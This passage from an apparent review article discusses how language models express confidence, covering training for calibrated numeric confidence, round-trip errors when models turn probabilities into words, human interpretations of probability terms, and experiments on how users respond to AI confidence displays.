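$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

As before, $q_i$ is the probability of writing the number $i$, and $y$ is the outcome. If a model writes 90 with probability 0.6 and 50 with probability 0.4, the penalty is 0.106 if the answer is right and 0.586 if it is wrong. Nobody has to know the correct confidence for each question in advance. On average, the penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest its true hit rate, such as 67 for a hit rate of two thirds. A model that did this would gain nothing from digit weighting, because it would have no other digits to average.

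Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, instead give the model a target number for each question. They sample ten answers and count how many match the most common one. They look up how often the model is right at that level of agreement, and shift that accuracy randomly by up to five points in either direction. For example, if the model is right 35% of the time when eight of ten answers match, the target is between 30% and 40%.

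The table shows results for models trained with each method. *ConfTuner* used training questions from one dataset, HotpotQA, and reports averages over that dataset and four others. The GPT-4.1-mini results on new subjects come from a model trained on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA together.

| Model and test questions | Discrimination before | Discrimination after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
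|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, *ConfTuner* average | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, *ConfTuner* average | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Ministral 8B, *ConfTuner* average | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
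| GPT-4.1-mini, medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The gains carried over to new subjects but were smaller. The gain in discrimination on law was not statistically significant, and calibration worsened on the questions about misconceptions. The very large improvements on the three training subjects may overstate what an ordinary user would see, because Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which the model's sampled answers all agreed.

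The improvement did not carry over to a different kind of confidence judgment. After learning to write a number for one question, GPT-4.1-mini was no better overall at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on that choice didn't improve its numbers either. A model can therefore learn one way of reporting confidence without getting better at using its uncertainty in general. Training on both tasks together worked better, and raised discrimination on the three new subjects to 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66.

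### Whether training adds levels

Correcting bias can't explain all of these gains, because discrimination rose too. The trained models' stated confidence must therefore reflect some real distinctions that the untrained models' stated confidence did not.

A discrimination of 0.68 doesn't require many confidence levels. A model with only two could reach it by giving the higher value to 68% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. The *ConfTuner* experiments suggest that a few levels provide most of the benefit. Llama reached a discrimination of 0.738 on HotpotQA when trained on a scale of 0–100 and 0.725 when trained on 0–9. When the researchers asked models trained on percentages to answer "high", "medium" or "low" instead, average discrimination fell by only 0.02 to 0.06.

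The number of distinct confidence values is a misleading measure of what training adds. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence clustered at 85%, 90% and 95% before training and became more varied afterwards, but the random amounts in the training targets encourage some of that variety. Two questions with the same level of agreement can, by chance, have targets of 32% and 38%. If the trained model reproduced all this noise, its Brier score would worsen by about 0.0008, the same as the average effect of rounding calibrated forecasts to the nearest ten points. The effect is small, but a difference of a few points between two of the trained model's stated confidences may mean nothing.

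Applying the rounding test to the trained model's numbers on new questions would show how many levels training adds. If ten bins do as well as 101, the finer distinctions add nothing useful.

### Testing the extra decimals

A confidence calculated from token probabilities can have as many decimals as the software will print, but the decimals mean little by themselves. Digit weighting produced 630 distinct values for the 872 film reviews. That is fewer than two reviews per value on average, too few to check whether each value had its own hit rate.

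A test has to pool answers, for example by taking everything a model rated 95%, sorting those answers by the weighted number, and comparing the hit rates of the upper and lower halves. Each half would need about 435 answers to reliably distinguish a true hit rate of 95% from one of 90%. Slightly more than half of the 872 film reviews had a stated confidence of 95%, so that dataset has only about half the answers needed for this split.

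If the halves differ, the next step is to assign each half its observed hit rate and see whether this improves the Brier score on new questions. Further splits are worth keeping only while the score keeps improving. The result would apply only to the model and prompt tested, since changing just the text around an answer can greatly change its token probabilities.

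## What readers take from a word, a round number or an exact number

A system may have good grounds for giving one answer 70% and another 80%, but the difference is useful only if it reaches the reader. Writing "likely" for both answers hides the difference. Printing 71.3% can suggest knowledge the system doesn't have, if readers take the decimal as a sign of careful work.

### From a number to a word and back

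Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, measured how much error 19 language models introduce when they put a probability into words. They gave each model a whole number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If a model turns 43 into "somewhat unlikely" and then turns that phrase into 35, the error is eight points. Each model completed both steps 150 times.

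A model that ignores the number and always gives 50 has an average error of 25 points. A limited vocabulary also makes some error unavoidable. If a model reads back only $k$ different values, each has to cover a bin about $100/k$ points wide. The average distance from a number to the midpoint of its bin is a quarter of that width, so the average error is at least $25/k$ points.

| Model | Distinct values read back | Lowest possible error | Actual error | Equal bins with the same error |
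|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 | under 1 |

The last column divides 25 by the actual error to give the number of equal bins that, used perfectly, would preserve as much of the original number. This was between five and six for GPT-5.5 and about four for Claude Opus 4.5. A writer and a reader who both applied the seven official US terms exactly would have an average error of 4.7 points between 1% and 99%. The best models did about as well with phrases of their own choosing.

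Limited vocabulary explains 1.7 points of the error for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, more than a third of the total for one and a quarter for the other. The rest comes from unevenly spaced values, or from a model choosing a phrase for one probability and reading it as another. This split between causes is rough because random variation inflates the count of distinct values. Gemma4 8B read back 20 distinct values and still had an error of 21 points. Given the same number five times, it chose about three different phrases, while GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same one.

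Four small models had average errors above 25 points, so they would have done better by answering 50 every time. One of them, Mistral 7B, returned numbers that matched the originals no better than a random pairing would.

### What people understand by "likely"

In that experiment, the same model wrote the words and read them. A human reader adds another error, because people assign their own probabilities to the words. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected 20 studies of what 52 expressions meant to students, doctors, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. The table shows some of these averages beside the official US ranges. The averages are as quoted in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017).

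| Term | Official range | People's average reading |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95–99% | 86% |
| very likely | 80–95% | 85% |
| likely | 55–80% | 69% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | 16% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | 8% |

The average readings of "almost certain" and "very likely" are one point apart, so readers who don't know the official list may miss the difference between its top two levels. The average reading of "unlikely" falls in the official range for "very unlikely". In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the official terms on 924 people. The participants' readings fitted the official ranges less well for negative terms than for positive ones.

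Averages also hide disagreement between individuals. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Several earlier reviews concluded that each person uses a given word fairly consistently, though some studies dispute this. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found average readings of 10% for "rare" and 84% for "very likely", with wide variation within and between studies.

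### Where models and people differ

Petridis and colleagues also asked the models directly what 11 expressions meant. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. They differed most from people on "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average is a poor guide here, because some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

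The models also gave somewhat higher values than people to most other words. People's averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96, so the models' readings are about five points higher per word. The gap looked about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but this difference was only borderline significant, and it was not significant when the models had to explain their answers.

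Suppose a model estimates a 25% chance, describes it as "unlikely", and then converts the word back to 22%. Its round-trip error is three points, but a person who takes "unlikely" to mean 16% is nine points below the estimate. If the word describes the risk of a side effect, that person will be too reassured.

A model can define a word much as people do and still use it differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected GPT-4o's answers to science questions and gave each phrase the probability that best predicted whether the answers were right. "Almost certain" received 68%, compared with 92% in the human ratings they collected, and "very likely" received 36%, compared with 85%. "I think" received 71%, although people rate it well below "very likely".

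These values aren't hit rates, because the method averages all the phrases in an answer and pulls phrases towards each other if they share short sequences of letters, as "likely" and "unlikely" do. It gave "likely" a value of zero, which may reflect only a few wrong answers. The evidence on maths problems is simpler. When GPT-4o's phrases were given the values people assign them, discrimination was 0.41, so a user who trusted the more confident phrases would have done worse than one who ignored them.

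### Printing the number beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, also assigns numeric ranges to a fixed list of terms. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested these terms on 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

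Adding the numbers helped in every country. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the rate of readings that fitted the IPCC's definitions, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. But even with the numbers, only 40% of people gave percentages that fitted, Verma, Howgego and Padma report. Budescu told them that some readers may have let their own opinion of the event influence their answers. Readers of an AI forecast could easily do the same.

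The order of the word and the number also affects how people read them. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes an experiment in which people named outcomes that fitted an expression. They tended to name outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range when the expression was "unlikely" or "unlikely (20% chance)", but their answers fell about evenly on either side of the correct one when it was "20% chance (unlikely)". People seem to be influenced most by the part that comes first, so a system that gives both should start with the number.

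Expressing confidence in numbers seems about as easy for models to learn as expressing it in words. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), models trained to give a number did about as well as models trained to use words. The choice can therefore depend on the reader. For the chance of a specific outcome, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* favours numbers, because they are unambiguous and readers can use them in calculations.

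### Whether numbers create an illusion of rigour

Critics worry that numbers create an illusion of rigour. If so, percentages should make people readier to act than words do, and less willing to wait for more information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and on a larger group of online participants. Each person read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, with the probabilities given either in words or in percentages.

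Instead, one group of 199 officials was more cautious with percentages than with words. On a seven-point scale, their average support for the rescue was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with percentages, while support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with percentages. Online participants were also more cautious when they saw percentages. In the other group of officials, support for action hardly differed overall between the two formats.

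The words and the percentages probably didn't mean the same thing to readers, so the result is less decisive than it looks. The researchers divided the scale into seven equal bins and replaced each word with the multiple of five nearest the middle of its bin. In one version of the rescue, this produced the following pairs.

| Event | Word | People's average reading of the word | Percentage shown instead |
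|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the site | likely | 69% | 65% |
| If so, the troops can bring them out alive | very likely | 85% | 80% |
| The raid harms civilians | unlikely | 16% | 35% |

The percentages describe a worse mission, with a 52% chance of success instead of 59% and about twice the risk to civilians. That alone could make readers more cautious and mask an illusion of rigour. On the other hand, people who saw words also saw a diagram of all seven terms in order, which may have brought their interpretations of the terms closer to the researchers'.

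All the percentages in the experiment were multiples of five, so it didn't test whether 71.3% makes a system look more expert than 70% does. It plausibly would, because readers may assume that people give only the digits they can justify, but a language model can produce an extra digit without that justification. A direct test would show readers the same answer with either 70% or 71.3%, then measure how expert they think the system is and how often they check the answer.

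Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser did find that using percentages can make the people giving the estimates less accurate. Officials who answered 35 factual and forecasting questions in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used the seven words, even after the researchers coarsened both sets of answers in the same way. Their estimates averaged 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words, and too many of the confident ones were wrong. Among the more accurate half of participants, the format made no significant difference. Training may help. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman reports that two minutes of it significantly improved national security officials' judgments.

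### What users infer from an ordinary answer

Many AI answers contain no stated confidence, so users have to judge their reliability from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini with the models' usual explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Discrimination, which measures how well estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, was 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants and 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' implicit confidence, taken from token probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

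The size of the gap depends on how the researchers handled ties. The paper's formula gives no credit when a right and a wrong answer have the same confidence, whereas the usual measure gives half credit. If they used the formula as printed, some of the gap exists only because people repeat round numbers and token probabilities are almost never equal.

In a further experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People's estimates rose with both the certainty expressed and the length of the explanation. However, long explanations didn't help people separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the statement of confidence.

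To simulate a model that matched its wording to its implicit confidence, the researchers then kept only the estimates people had made when the two happened to agree. Calibration and discrimination both improved. Three verbal levels were therefore enough to convey some of the information that ordinary explanations leave out.

However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that the model's answer is doubtful doesn't help people who have no better answer. The models are old and the questions are hard for non-specialists, so the result may not apply to users who know the subject or can look things up.

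### Labels and percentages in AI answers

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence displays in an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a label for high or low confidence, some with "85%" or "30%", and others with sources or nothing added.

Labels produced the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest, but the difference was only about an eighth of a standard deviation. As in the hostage experiment, the two formats also differ in content. "85%" implies a 15% chance of error, which a high-confidence label leaves unstated.

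The level of confidence made little difference either. Across the formats, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a five-point scale and low-confidence answers at 3.62. If the gap between 85% and 30% matters so little to casual readers, a difference of one percentage point probably won't matter to them at all. But the participants only rated a screenshot, and people who have to act on a number may pay it more attention.

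The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed interpreted confidence percentages differently. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. Extra digits can't help readers who misunderstand what the number measures. Most of those interviewed preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but others found them vague because nothing explained how the system had calculated them.

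Studies of how people respond to AI confidence have mixed results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made users check more and follow fewer wrong suggestions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging made users accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

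These findings are compatible, because a warning improves decisions only if it appears mostly on wrong answers and the user has a better alternative. Suppose a model hedges on 40 questions and is right on 20 of them. A user who ignores the model's answers to those questions ends up with four more correct answers if they could get 24 right alone, but six fewer if they could get only 14.

A more detailed display of uncertainty can make people rely more on an AI system without improving their judgment. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking the uncertainty of individual words or word fragments with marking that of larger units. Marking words or fragments made people agree with the AI system more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marking the relations within an answer made them click fewer links and search the web less. The experiment varied which part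 of the answer carried a mark rather than the number of steps on a probability scale.

### Rounding, ranges and track records

Suppose the confidence a model states across repeated replies to a question averages 71.3% and mostly falls between 64% and 78%. Of 100 similar past answers with about that confidence, 62 were right. There are several ways to present this to a reader.

Rounding to "about 70%" drops a decimal that is meaningless given how much replies vary, and it loses almost no accuracy. But readers can't tell from the rounded number that replies vary, or that such answers have been right only 62% of the time.

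A range can mean several things. "64–78%" shows how unstable the system's figure is, because another reply would probably fall within that range. It doesn't show where the true hit rate lies, and the observed 62% is outside it. The range in "likely (55–80%)" gives only the limits of a category. It isn't based on a measurement, and it leaves out a best estimate that could change a decision. A third kind of range comes from the track record. With 62 right answers out of 100, the true hit rate is probably between 52% and 72%.

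A reader who has to make a single decision now, with fixed payoffs, should use the best estimate. The range is useful for deciding whether to wait, ask again or look for more evidence. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) makes a similar distinction between likelihood and confidence in intelligence analysis.

Lewis proposes stating the best estimate and its instability separately, which would give "71%, with most replies between 64% and 78%". If house rules require a verbal category, its default range can be too wide. Budescu advised an IPCC meeting on communication (2016) to let authors give a narrower range where the data support one, such as "Likely (65%–75%)".

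A track record is the only one of these displays that can reveal bias. A reader who sees "71%; 62 of 100 similar answers were right" can lower the 71%. People also seem to give weight to their experience of a system's accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI system's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the type of display no longer affected trust once people learned whether the answer was right.

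People who are told that an AI system has a good record don't always rely on it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the system had historically been right about 76% of the time. Participants got 37% of questions right on their own and 50% after seeing the system's answers. If that record held for these questions, they would have done far better by accepting every answer.

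That figure was an overall accuracy rate, so users couldn't tell from it which answers to doubt. They could tell from a separate rate for each confidence level, if accuracy differs between levels and the past questions resemble the new one. None of these experiments gave users such rates, so the effect on their decisions remains to be tested.
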